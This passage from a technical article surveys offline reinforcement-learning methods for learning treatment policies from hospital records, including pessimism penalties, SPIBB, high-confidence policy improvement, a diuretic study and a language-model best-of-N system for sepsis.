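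A greedy learner, which maximises $\hat V$ alone, lacks this protection. The same steps show only that $V(\hat\pi)\ge V(\pi^*)-R(\pi^*)-R(\hat\pi)$, and $\hat\pi$ may be the most uncertain policy in the class, chosen because $\hat V$ overestimates its value. An analyst therefore has to bound the error of every candidate policy to guarantee a good result.

Suppose doctors gave every kind of patient the best treatment at least 25% of the time, and gave some useless treatment to one patient in 10,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the greedy guarantee then needs 2,500 times as many records as the pessimistic one. If the best policy is poorly covered, the pessimistic learner still does nearly as well as any well-covered policy in the class, falling short by at most twice that policy's uncertainty. Jin and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that the dependence on the best policy's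 coverage is unavoidable.

Their uncertainty term is a multiplier $\beta$ times a measure of spread. For a deterministic policy in ordinary cases, the spread is about

$$\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{1}{\mu(\pi(x_i)\mid x_i)}}\ \approx\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_{\mathrm{eff}}}} .$$

This term contains no outcomes, unlike the sample variance in the earlier penalty, so a policy can't reduce it by matching only survivors. But it doesn't separate the good and bad policies in the coin-toss example, because they all have the same spread. In that example, the protection comes from $\beta$, which grows with the richness of the class.

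Even for two drugs that doctors gave equally often and the simplest class of policies that the theorem distinguishes, guaranteeing a result within 10 percentage points of the best, with 95% confidence, takes about 3.6 million records. In practice, Jin and colleagues choose the penalty by cross-validation, which gives up the formal guarantee. The method also needs the true probabilities $\mu$, which advertising systems and randomised trials can record. The paper leaves the case of estimated probabilities, which includes most hospital data, to later research.

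### Shrinking the weights

An analyst can also leave the objective alone and make the estimate less volatile. Capping every weight at $M$ is the simplest way, but a low cap removes most of the differences between policies. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* applies a threshold $\tau$ to the correction in the doubly robust estimate:

$$\hat V_\tau(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_i\Big[\hat r(x_i,\pi(x_i))+\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_i=\pi(x_i)\}}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\,\mathbf 1\Big\{\frac{1}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\le\tau\Big\}\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

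If the inverse probability is above $\tau$, the estimate uses only the outcome model. The 2026 paper derives a formula for the threshold that minimises the mean squared error of each policy's estimate, so the learner can adjust the threshold as it searches. In an application to insurance marketing, the learned rule had a higher expected profit than the baselines.

Minimising an estimate's error doesn't necessarily make it cautious. When the weights are too large, this estimator moves towards the model's prediction. If the model overestimates how well rare treatments work, as it did in sepsis, the clipped estimate will too.

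*Implicit exploration* has a bias with a known direction. Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, add a small constant $\gamma$ to the denominator of every weight:

$$\hat V_\gamma(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)+\gamma}\,r_i .$$

On average each action then contributes a fraction $\mu/(\mu+\gamma)$ of its true share. With $\gamma=0.05$, a drug that doctors gave half the time keeps 91% of its value, and one that they gave 1% of the time keeps 17%. The total bias is $-\gamma\,C_\gamma(\pi)$, where

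$$C_\gamma(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\Big[\sum_a\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)+\gamma}\,\bar r(x,a)\Big].$$

The estimator is therefore pessimistic about poorly covered actions without a separate penalty. Gabbianelli and colleagues prove that, with probability $1-\delta$, the chosen policy falls short of any other policy $\pi^*$ in a finite class $\Pi$ by at most

$$\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{\gamma n}+2\gamma\,C_\gamma(\pi^*).$$

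The proof treats overestimates and underestimates separately. When rewards are never negative, the estimate is never negative either, so its extreme errors are all overestimates, and those are the ones to control. With 10,000 records, 1,000 candidate policies, 95% confidence and a best policy whose treatments doctors chose half the time, the resulting bound limits the shortfall to at most about 16 percentage points, while the bound of Jin and colleagues is still above 100 points.

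Gabbianelli and colleagues also criticise explicit penalties because, if the penalty is too large, the learner may select a policy that has never earned any recorded reward over one with a good but uncertain record, as happened with a large $\lambda$ in the coin-toss example. Implicit exploration avoids this because its bias is proportional to the reward, but it requires rewards that are never negative. With the rewards of +100 and −100 often used in sepsis research, shrinking the weights would also shrink the losses from rare treatments that killed people, making those treatments look better.

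*Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (Girard, Bibaut and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that also collects data, updating its policy after every decision using capped weights and a variance penalty. The paper assumes that a policy close to the best one in value is also close to it in chi-squared divergence. In the most favourable case, with a finite number of adjustable parameters, the total loss compared with always using the best policy grows only like $\log^2 T$ over $T$ decisions. Losing overlap does not change the power of $T$ for such simple classes, but it does for richer ones. In one intermediate case, the total loss grows like $T^{0.50}$ without overlap and $T^{0.43}$ with it, or about 1,000 against 370 after a million decisions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

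"Without overlap" needs qualifying, because the theory also requires the logarithm of every policy's probabilities to be well behaved. Girard and colleagues note that in practice this means keeping the probabilities away from zero. A hospital with a fixed set of old records can't arrange that afterwards.

### Distance or uncertainty

Some of these methods keep the policy close to practice, while others keep it close to policies whose outcomes can be estimated reliably from the log. These aims often agree because rarely used treatments have few records, but they differ when the log is large enough to hold many records of even a rarely used treatment.

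Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, compare them directly. Their distance penalty is proportional to the total variation between the learned policy and observed practice, which for a single decision is the share of probability that the policy moves to other actions. With two drugs and a penalty of strength $\alpha$, moving a share $\varepsilon$ of patients from A to B changes the objective by

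$$\varepsilon\,(\hat r_B-\hat r_A)-\alpha\,\varepsilon .$$

The learner switches to B if B looks better by more than $\alpha$, regardless of how many patients are in the comparison. Suppose $\alpha=0.10$ and doctors gave B to 1% of patients. In a log of a million patients, 10,000 took B, and the standard error of about half a percentage point is small enough to establish an 8-point advantage for B. The learner still doesn't switch, because 8 points is less than $\alpha$. In a log of 200 patients, two took B. If both lived, and 70% of those on A did, B looks 30 points better and the learner gives it to everyone.

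An uncertainty penalty handles both cases correctly, because data on two patients are consistent with almost any survival rate, while data on 10,000 narrow the range. The uncertainty term of Jin and colleagues is roughly $\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)/n}$, so distance from practice ($\chi^2$) still raises the penalty, but by less as the number of records ($n$) grows.

Buckman and colleagues prove that a distance penalty is an uncertainty penalty that assumes the largest possible uncertainty about every departure from practice. A tighter measure of uncertainty would therefore always give a better guarantee. They also show that a method with a fixed distance penalty may not find the best policy even with unlimited data. They expected better uncertainty estimates to make methods such as BCQ and CQL obsolete, but in 2020 they knew of no usable measure of uncertainty for neural networks except the trivial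 one, which assumes the maximum. Distance penalties therefore remained the only practical choice with a theoretical justification.

Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. In a small grid world, the uncertainty-based learner approached the best policy as the log grew, but the distance-based learner did not. In simple video games, where they could use only the distance-based learner, it imitated a good player and improved somewhat on a poorer one. The exception was *Freeway*, where the distance-based learner barely improved on imitation, while a learner with no penalty came close to the best possible play on logs with a moderate amount of random action.

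Confounding is another reason to keep some penalty on distance in medicine. If confounding makes B look better than it is, an uncertainty penalty will still allow the switch to B in the log of a million, because a log that large leaves little sampling error. A distance penalty doesn't correct the confounding, but it limits how far the policy can move because of it. The argument for letting a policy depart from observed practice wherever data are plentiful is most convincing when a computer or a trial assigned the treatments with known probabilities.

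### Pessimism is not the only defensible rule

Both kinds of penalty assume that a learner should be wary of what it doesn't know. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested that assumption in the simplest setting, a single situation with $k$ actions and $n_i$ records of action $i$. They consider rules that choose

$$\arg\max_i\ \hat r_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

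where $\hat r_i$ is the average recorded outcome. A negative $\alpha$ gives pessimism, zero gives the greedy rule, and a positive $\alpha$ gives optimism, which favours actions with few records. Surprisingly, all three have the same worst-case shortfall up to a logarithmic factor, about $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of records of the rarest action. That action may be the best one, which a pessimist will miss, or a bad one, which an optimist may choose.

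This is compatible with the result of Jin and colleagues. Their guarantee is strong when the records cover the best policy well, and the worst case includes worlds where they don't. The rules succeed under different conditions:

- Pessimism does well if at least one good action has many records.
- Optimism does well if all the actions worse than some good one have many records, even if the good one has few.
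- The greedy rule's guarantee needs a good action and everything worse than it to have many records.

The condition for pessimism is usually easier to meet. Xiao and colleagues assume that the well-recorded actions are chosen at random. With ten actions, five of them well recorded, pessimism has a better bound than optimism at least 99.6% of the time. With two actions, neither rule has an advantage. In their simulations, pessimism also became the best rule in nearly all cases as the number of actions grew. Pessimism has an even greater advantage if doctors tend to choose good treatments. But optimism does better if they have consistently used poor treatments and hardly ever tried the good ones.

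Xiao and colleagues prove that for any rule there is some situation where its shortfall is arbitrarily many times larger than that of another reasonable rule. They can justify pessimism with a different standard, which divides the shortfall by the difficulty of estimating the best treatment's value. By that standard, pessimism is nearly optimal and the other two rules can be arbitrarily bad. But the standard is lenient when the best treatment has few records, which is where pessimism fails, so accepting it already requires some sympathy for pessimism.

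Buckman and colleagues argue more practically that most real problems have many bad policies, few good ones, and too little data to judge most of them, so a policy that looks good by mistake is probably bad. Safety is another reason for pessimism, which these theorems leave out. They measure the shortfall from the best available action, so they count a missed cure and a harmful new treatment equally if the loss is the same size. A hospital that has to show its new policy is no worse than current practice can use the lower bound that pessimism maximises, whereas a hospital that chose its policy optimistically would usually need a trial before using it.

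## Diuretics in hospital: keeping current practice where evidence is thin

A learner can change some decisions and leave the rest as they were, instead of penalising every departure from practice. A study of diuretics shows how much this can help with evaluation.

Loop diuretics make the kidneys excrete more salt and water. Doctors give them to patients who are short of breath because fluid has collected in their lungs, often from heart failure, but disagree about when to start and stop treatment. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) used a procedure they call PROP-RL to learn a policy for this decision from 36,570 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2015 and 2019. All the patients were adults who came in through the emergency department and needed extra oxygen within a day.

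The policy makes one yes-or-no decision a day for roughly the first eight days of a stay. This is much easier to evaluate than a choice among 25 doses every four hours. Each decision uses only the previous day's measurements, which avoids the AI Clinician's problem of a "state" that partly describes the effects of treatment. The only reward comes at the end of the record and is +100 if the patient was discharged alive or −100 if they died in hospital.

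### From records to a policy

Lee and colleagues set aside the 6,805 stays from 2019 for a final test and divided the earlier ones into training and validation sets in ten ways. For each division, a neural network compressed 243 features of the patient's condition, and a clustering algorithm sorted the results into 20 to 160 states. They estimated the behaviour policy as the share of patients in each state who got a diuretic.

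The learning algorithm combined batch-constrained Q-learning with a penalty for entering poorly recorded situations. The researchers chose its settings, including the definition of the states, by weighted importance sampling across all ten divisions. They rejected any candidate whose effective sample size was below 10% of the validation set. They chose a version with 60 states and retrained it on all the data from 2015 to 2018.

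To check the states, they compared estimated mortality under the doctors' policy in 2019 with actual mortality, and both were 6.2%. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the effective sample size for the doctors' policy was the full 6,805 stays. Every stay therefore had the same weight, and the estimate had to equal actual mortality.

### Where the policy defers

Before the final test, Lee and colleagues modified the policy to leave the decision to the doctors in "unimportant" states, where they estimated that the choice made little difference to the outcome. They also tuned the cut-off for "unimportant" on the validation data. The table shows the result for the patient-days in the test set.

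| Type of state | Number of states | Policy | Patient-days | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unimportant | 36 | Leaves the choice to doctors | 31,832 | 0 |
| Agrees with the majority | 22 | Always takes the doctors' more common action | 18,819 | 1,940 |
| Divergent | 2 | Always gives a diuretic | 2,940 | 1,918 |

The policy therefore changes about 7% of all decisions, and half of those changes come from two states. Doctors gave a diuretic about 35% of the time in these two states, so the policy has support and reasonable overlap there.

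Deferring to doctors' current practice helps because it gives a decision an importance weight of exactly 1. In a state where the drug hardly matters, the estimated values of treating and not treating are almost equal, and which one is higher depends on chance errors. A learner that always picks the higher one will overrule doctors for no good reason and leave fewer hospital stays that can be used in the evaluation.

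Without deferral, no candidate policy reached the 10% cut-off for effective sample size, so the study has no usable estimate of the policy's value before deferral was added. The final policy matches doctors on 93% of days. If matches were independent, it would match a whole eight-day stay 55% of the time, which is not far from its effective sample size of 47% in the test set. By the same rough calculation, the candidates without deferral must have disagreed with doctors on at least a quarter of days to fall below 10%.

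PROP-RL defers to current practice where it estimates that the choice of treatment makes little difference, rather than where evidence is thin. The average state had 3,769 patient-days in the development data, so most of the 36 unimportant states were well recorded. PROP-RL handles rare actions through its learning algorithm instead. Lee and colleagues also favour deferring because doctors who get too many unhelpful alerts start to ignore them. But a small estimated effect can also come from confounding. If doctors give diuretics to sicker patients and the drug helps them, the benefit and the extra risk may cancel out in the records.

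### The estimated gain

On the 2019 stays, mortality under the policy was estimated at 5.7%, compared with 6.2% under the doctors. The effective sample size was 3,168. The 95% interval for the reduction was −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points, which just includes zero, although a one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.03.

The result looks stronger among the 2,152 stays that included a divergent state, where mortality fell from 3.8% to an estimated 2.2%, with an interval for the reduction of 0.38 to 2.75 points. These stays account for nearly the whole gain, with about 34 fewer deaths (1.58% of 2,152) compared with 35 across all 6,805 stays (0.52%). The effective sample size was 550, which amounts to about 12 deaths at 2.2% mortality. Lee and colleagues describe this as high confidence, which seems generous because a few unusual patients could change the estimate.

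The subgroup figures are also hard to interpret as a comparison of the same patients. A patient's state depends partly on earlier treatment, so the policy influences who reaches a divergent state.

Confounding is also possible. Patients in the two states were older than average and had mild kidney impairment, which Lee and colleagues suggest may have made doctors hesitate to give the drug. They argue that these patients could still benefit, because high levels of BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain, indicate excess fluid. BNP averaged 540 in one state and 406 in the other, compared with 397 for all patients, so the argument fits the first state better. If doctors withheld the drug from patients who looked frail in some unrecorded way, those patients' deaths would make the drug look more effective than it is.

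Other evaluation methods showed similar improvements, but the results depended heavily on how the states were defined and how the data were divided. When the researchers kept deferral but used only one division and one definition of the states, the worst resulting policy had an estimated mortality of 7.5%, higher than under the doctors' own decisions.

### Counting the records

A method called safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) ties deference directly to the amount of evidence. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, count how many times each action occurs in each state. If an action has fewer than $m$ records in a state, the new policy must keep its old probability:

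$$\pi(a\mid x)=\mu(a\mid x)\quad\text{if } n(x,a)<m .$$

The learner adds up the probabilities of the remaining actions and assigns the total to the one with the highest estimated value. Suppose 264 patients in one state each received one of three drugs, and $m=50$.

| Drug | Records | Survivors | Share in practice | Choosing the best average | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 140 (70%) | 75.8% | 0 | 0 |
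| B | 60 | 48 (80%) | 22.7% | 0 | 98.5% |
| C | 4 | 4 (100%) | 1.5% | 100% | 1.5% |
| Effective sample size | | | 264 | 4 | 62 |

A learner that uses only averages gives everyone drug C based on data from four patients. SPIBB keeps C's share at 1.5% and moves all of A's patients to B. Its policy changes most decisions, but there are still 62 effective records for evaluating it on this one decision.

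The rule limits uncertainty more directly than it limits distance from practice. In a state with 100,000 records, the learner could choose an action with only 50, even though each of those 50 records would have a weight of about 2,000. The probability assigned to rare actions also needs careful handling in a hospital, because doctors presumably had reasons for choosing those four patients for drug C. A computer that assigns C at random to 1.5% of similar patients matches how often doctors chose it but ignores their reasons. PROP-RL avoids this by leaving the whole decision to the doctor.

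SPIBB comes with a guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's value is no lower than $V(\mu)-\zeta$, where

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\log\frac{2|X||A|\,2^{|X|}}{\delta}}-\big(\hat V(\pi)-\hat V(\mu)\big).$$

Here $|X|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, and $\hat V$ is a value computed from a model fitted to the records. The square-root term bounds the possible error, and the estimated improvement offsets it. The proof treats a run of copied decisions as part of the well-recorded decision before it. The log already contains such runs because the doctors who produced it followed the same practice. Only the estimates for well-recorded actions then affect the comparison.

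The guarantee assumes a finite number of states that capture everything relevant about the patient, an unchanging process, a known behaviour policy, and records produced by that policy. Even then, it requires values of $m$ far too large for medicine. With PROP-RL's 60 states, two actions, rewards of ±100 and discount of 1%, the error term falls below 200 points, the full range of outcomes, only when $m$ is about 4 million, whereas the development data contained 226,178 patient-days in total. The theorem justifies the form of the rule, but users have to choose $m$ by experiment.

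Laroche and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, repeating each experiment 100,000 times with new data. In a 25-square grid, ordinary learning improved on the existing policy on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from large logs, because a few actions still had only one or two records. They also tested a variant of the rule that can lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it. If all four patients on drug C had died, this variant would stop using C. The variant has no guarantee, but it was usually safer and better than the original rule. Even in the worst 1% of runs, it stayed above the existing policy's value.

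Most hospital data do not meet the condition that the behaviour policy be known. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) estimate the policy from observed action frequencies and prove that the guarantee still holds with an extra error term, which shrinks as the number of recorded sequences grows. In their experiments, using the estimate reduced performance only slightly compared with knowing the true policy.

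The sharp cut-off at $m$ is also somewhat arbitrary, since an action with 49 records is hardly less certain than one with 50. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces it with a budget. Every shift in probability uses up some of the budget, in proportion to the uncertainty about the actions involved:

$$\sum_a e(x,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid x)-\mu(a\mid x)\big|\le\varepsilon .$$

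With $e=1/\sqrt{n(x,a)}$ and a budget of 0.1, the learner in the three-drug example could move 50% of patients from A to B, or 17.5% from A to C. The theoretical guarantee is looser than SPIBB's, but average results and safety were both better in the experiments.

### Testing each departure

Neither of these count-based rules accounts for how much better the new action looks. In *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation*, Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues (2020) introduced *expert-supervised reinforcement learning*, which accounts for both the size of the benefit and its uncertainty. The method starts with a probability distribution over possible models of the disease, updates it with the records, and draws many models from it. It chooses the best action in each state by a vote across half of the models, then uses the other half to estimate the probability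 that this action is no better than the doctors' most common one. If that probability is below a chosen risk level $\alpha$, the policy takes the new action; otherwise it takes the doctors' most common one. The calculation works backwards from the last decision, so each test assumes that later decisions follow the same rule.

If we treat every survival rate in the three-drug example as equally likely before seeing the data, drug C wins the vote with about two thirds of the models, but there is a 17% chance that it is no better than A. The policy therefore keeps A when $\alpha$ is 5% or 10%. Drug B would have passed at 10%, since the chance that it is no better than A is only about 7%, but the procedure tests only the winner of the vote. Given the same records, SPIBB switches to B. Raising $\alpha$ to 20% would allow a switch to C, which four patients in the records received.

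Doctors can interpret $\alpha$ more easily than a count. When $\alpha$ is 5%, each departure from current practice has less than a one-in-twenty chance of failing to improve on it, provided the model and its starting assumptions are right and there is no unmeasured confounding.

Sonabend-W and colleagues applied the method to 12,991 sepsis patients, with 1,000 states and the usual 25 doses. The learned policy hardly departed from the physicians' decisions. The training data held only about four decisions per combination of state and dose, so few departures could have passed the test. The researchers concluded that the data gave no support for improving on the physicians' decisions. That conclusion is reasonable for a state description this detailed, but a coarser one would put more records in each state and might lead to a different conclusion.

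### Testing the whole policy

A hospital could instead let the learner change the policy freely and then test the finished version once. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses a fifth of the records to find one candidate policy and the rest to calculate a lower confidence bound on its value. If the bound reaches the user's floor, the procedure returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. Testing only one candidate matters because two tests at a 5% error rate can give up to a 10% chance of approving a bad policy.

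For outcomes between 0 and 1, write $X_i=w_ir_i$ for each weighted outcome. Their most cautious bound is

$$\frac1n\sum_i\min(X_i,c)-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}-\sqrt{\frac{2\,s^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c$ caps the weighted outcomes and $s^2$ is their variance after capping. The bound needs no assumption about the shape of their distribution. Thomas and colleagues also try a $t$-test and a bootstrap, which are less demanding but only approximately valid.

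Suppose that in the hospital that gave drug B to 10% of its patients, 70% survive on B and 60% survive under current practice. With 1,000 test records and 95% confidence, the cautious bound for always giving B is 40% and the $t$-test's is 57%. Both are below 60%, so both tests reject a policy that would save one more patient in ten. With 10,000 records, the bounds rise to 62% and 66%, and the policy passes both tests. When outcomes are never negative, missing support makes this test stricter, because it causes plain importance sampling to underestimate the policy's value.

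The method also stays close to current practice to avoid overfitting. When records are few, it considers only mixtures of the old policy and a new one, and uses cross-validation to choose how much of the new one to include. In *Mountain Car*, a standard simulated control task, this reduced the recorded runs needed for a safe improvement from 900 to 400 under the cautious bound. In all the experiments with the repeated version, the method approved a policy worse than the floor in fewer than 1% of trials, against an allowed rate of 5%.

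Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, studied when to switch from an existing controller to a policy that is still learning. They train the policy in rounds, calculate a bootstrap lower bound on its performance after each round, and switch once that bound exceeds the existing controller's average result. In two simulated control tasks, they could check the estimates by running the policies. Weighted importance sampling never detected that a learned policy had become better, even after ten rounds. A model-based estimate and a weighted doubly robust estimate did detect it, in one case by the fourth round.

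They then tried the procedure on sepsis records with a policy from batch-constrained Q-learning. The three estimators disagreed:

- Weighted importance sampling put the policy slightly above the doctors on average, but its lower bound stayed below them.
- The model-based lower bound failed to detect any improvement over training, which Abdelwahed and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of modelling the disease.
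- The weighted doubly robust estimate and its lower bound both rose above the doctors' value, which would have approved the switch.

Whether to switch would therefore have depended on the estimator. The approval deserves the least trust, because Luo and colleagues' doubly robust estimates ranked even random treatment above the doctors. The test set was also too small to divide, so the researchers reused it at every round, which weakens the 95% guarantee.

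Lee and colleagues tested their diuretic policy once on the 2019 stays, which is close to Thomas and colleagues' procedure. The policy outperformed the doctors in 96.7% of bootstrap samples, so it would narrowly pass at 95% confidence and fail at 99%.

### When practice is a poor fallback

All these methods offer some assurance relative to current practice, which is of little use if current practice is bad. In simulations, Laroche and colleagues varied the quality of the existing policy. When it was only a tenth of the way from random choice to the best possible policy, ordinary learning was safer than SPIBB on small logs and performed better on average. SPIBB was too cautious until the logs grew. When the existing policy was very good, only SPIBB remained safe. The case for deferring to doctors therefore depends on how good the doctors are, which cannot be determined from value estimates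 of the new policy alone.

The guarantees also concern average outcomes, so a policy can satisfy them while preserving or even widening unequal treatment. Suppose doctors gave a beneficial drug to 200 of 1,000 patients in one group and 4 of 100 in another, and the state records which group a patient belongs to. With a threshold of 50, SPIBB gives the drug to everyone in the large group and to 4% of the small one. The gap in treatment grows from 16 percentage points to 96. The policy satisfies the guarantee because nobody in the small group is treated less often than before, but the group that doctors had neglected does not share in the improvement. Pooling the groups would provide enough records, but would require assuming that the drug works equally well in both.

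Checking for such effects takes more data than most hospitals have. Black patients made up 792 of the 2019 stays in the diuretics study. If the overall effective share of 47% and mortality of 6.2% applied to them, their estimate would be based on about 370 effective stays and 23 deaths. Its standard error would be about 1.3 percentage points, more than twice the estimated gain for all patients.

Thomas and colleagues' procedure partly solves this problem because the user sets the minimum performance a new policy must meet. A hospital could require a specific survival rate instead of only matching its past results. But if no candidate policy passes, the hospital continues its current practice, even if that practice also falls below the minimum.

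### Small steps and new data

Defenders of cautious methods can reply that a hospital can change its policy in stages. It can make a small, well-supported change, watch the results, and learn the next change from the new records. Smaller steps keep the mean squared weight low. Moving from 10% use of drug B to 100% in one step gives a mean squared weight of 10, but if the hospital goes through 20%, 40% and 80% on the way, no step has a mean squared weight above 1.67.

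Thomas and colleagues built Daedalus, an iterative version of their procedure that deploys each approved policy and uses its results in the next search. After 200 runs of *Mountain Car*, it reached an average score of 0.7 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.6 from learning once on 200 runs of the original policy. Better policies produce more data about the good parts of the problem, which makes further improvements easier to confirm.

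The errors can accumulate, though. Over ten steps with a 5% error rate each, the chance of at least one bad approval could be as high as 50%. If each step may also be one point worse than the policy before it, ten steps may lose ten points. Keeping the floor fixed at the original policy's value, as Thomas and colleagues do in their experiments, prevents this decline.

New data also accumulate slowly where they are most needed. In the three-drug example, SPIBB keeps C at 1.5%, so a hospital would need about 3,300 patients in that state to collect 50 records of its use. A drug with no past use stays at zero indefinitely. Because SPIBB gives A to nobody after the first step, the new records can't show whether abandoning it was a mistake. The variant that drops unpromising rare actions makes the lack of data worse, and Laroche and colleagues acknowledge that it may be better to keep trying those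 actions when learning will be repeated.

Monitoring is easier when a policy changes only a few kinds of decision. Suppose Michigan randomly assigned patients to the diuretic policy or usual care, and the estimated benefits are real. The trial would need about 65,000 stays, or more than nine years of admissions at the 2019 rate, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 6.2% to 5.7% across all patients. Among stays that include a divergent state, it would need about 3,700, which would take less than two years. The trial would take longer if the true benefit is smaller than estimated, which is likely when researchers focus on the states where a learned policy disagrees most with doctors.

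## A language model that proposes sepsis treatments: limiting the number of candidates

Another way to keep a policy near practice is to have a model of doctors' decisions suggest a few treatments, then pick the best one. The choice stays closer to the model when there are fewer suggestions. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* applies this idea to the usual sepsis task, which has 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Pei, Bo and colleagues call their system R-LLMC.

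### Proposing and choosing

A small language model takes the patient's measurements as labelled text and outputs two digits from 0 to 4, one for each drug. Pei and colleagues trained it only to imitate clinicians' recorded choices. Rather than letting it write freely, they read off the probability it gives each valid digit, which yields an exact probability $p(a)$ for each of the 25 treatments. The system draws $N$ candidates from this distribution, eight in the main version, and a separate value model picks one. Another language model then writes an explanation. Because the explanation is written after the choice, it cannot influence the treatment and does not reveal why the system chose it.

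The value model uses implicit Q-learning, one of the methods in Luo and colleagues' comparison. Unlike ordinary Q-learning, it builds its training targets only from recorded treatments. It fits a state value $V(s)$ by minimising

$$\big|\tau-\mathbf 1\{z<0\}\big|\,z^2,\qquad z=Q(s,a)-V(s),$$

over the records, and then trains $Q(s,a)$ towards $r+\gamma V(s')$. With $\tau=0.8$, setting $V$ too low costs four times as much as setting it too high. If half the recorded treatments in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 1, the fitted value is 0.8, not the average of 0.5. The model therefore assumes that later decisions will resemble the better ones in the records.

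This keeps extrapolated values out of the training targets, but they can still affect the final choice because the value model must score every candidate, including those with few records. Pei and colleagues add a filter for this reason. Three networks each produce two estimates of a treatment's value. The system averages each estimate across the networks and treats a large gap between the two averages as a warning. The cut-off is the 75th percentile of the gaps for recorded decisions in the validation data. Among the candidates that pass, the system chooses the one with the highest value, using the lower of the two averages. If none pass, it considers them all.

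The warning is fairly weak because averaging hides disagreement among the three networks, and because both estimates are trained on the same targets and so can be wrong in the same way. Pei and colleagues say that the gap is not a calibrated measure of uncertainty.

Together, the filter and the values rank all 25 treatments. Let $F(a)$ be the total proposal probability of treatment $a$ and everything ranked below it, and $F^-(a)$ the same total without $a$. All $N$ candidates rank no higher than $a$ with probability $F(a)^N$, and all rank strictly lower with probability $F^-(a)^N$. The system therefore chooses $a$ with probability

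$$\pi_N(a)=F(a)^N-F^-(a)^N .$$

If the top-ranked treatment has a proposal probability of 0.1, the system chooses it with probability $1-0.9^8$, or 57%. An evaluator can use these exact probabilities in the importance weights, which would not be possible with free-text recommendations.

### How the number of candidates limits departure

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the final choice and the proposal satisfies

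$$D(\pi_N\,\|\,p)\le\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Earlier researchers had treated this expression as the exact divergence. The table gives a worked example with three treatments. The proposal assigns them probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%, and the value model ranks them in the opposite order.

| Candidates ($N$) | Ranked first (10%) | Ranked second (40%) | Ranked last (50%) | Divergence | Upper bound |
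|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 34% | 59% | 6% | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 57% | 43% | 0.4% | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 32 | 97% | 3% | 0% | 2.11 | 2.50 |

A treatment's probability can rise at most $N$-fold, but it can fall nearly to zero. With eight candidates, the system almost never chooses the treatment that was most likely under the proposal.

The bound can be loose when few treatments are likely. Beirami and colleagues show that with two equally likely options, the divergence never exceeds 0.69, however large $N$ becomes. R-LLMC's proposals are spread about as widely as seven equally likely treatments, for which the divergence at $N=8$ is 1.15, so the bound is fairly tight here.

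*EMaQ* (Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu, 2020) used the same method earlier in reinforcement learning. It draws $N$ actions from a model of the behaviour policy and takes the one with the highest estimated value, both in training and in use. With $N = 1$, this imitates the behaviour policy. As $N$ grows, the result approaches the best policy that uses only actions with some probability under the model. If the model is inaccurate, a large $N$ makes it more likely that the draws include actions outside the data, whose estimated values may be badly wrong. This matters for R-LLMC because its language model gives every treatment some probability, so only a small $N$ keeps rare treatments out of the candidates.

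*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses how errors in the value model affect the result. Its bound on the shortfall from a good policy has two terms. The first shrinks roughly like $1/N$, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows like $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the value model's typical error on answers drawn from the proposal, so at $N=8$ it is 2.8 times as large as at $N=1$. In the paper's experiments on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with $N$ at first and then fell.

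They conclude that $N$ is a weak safeguard because it has to do two jobs, finding good answers and limiting the damage from errors. Their alternative uses a chi-squared penalty, which leads to

$$\pi(a)=p(a)\,\max\Big\{0,\frac{\hat r(a)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big\},$$

where $\hat r$ is the estimated value, $\beta$ sets the caution and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A treatment's probability then depends on how much better it looks, whereas best-of-$N$ uses only the ranking and reacts just as strongly to a trivial difference. With 25 treatments and known proposal probabilities, a hospital could calculate this policy directly without drawing candidates at all.

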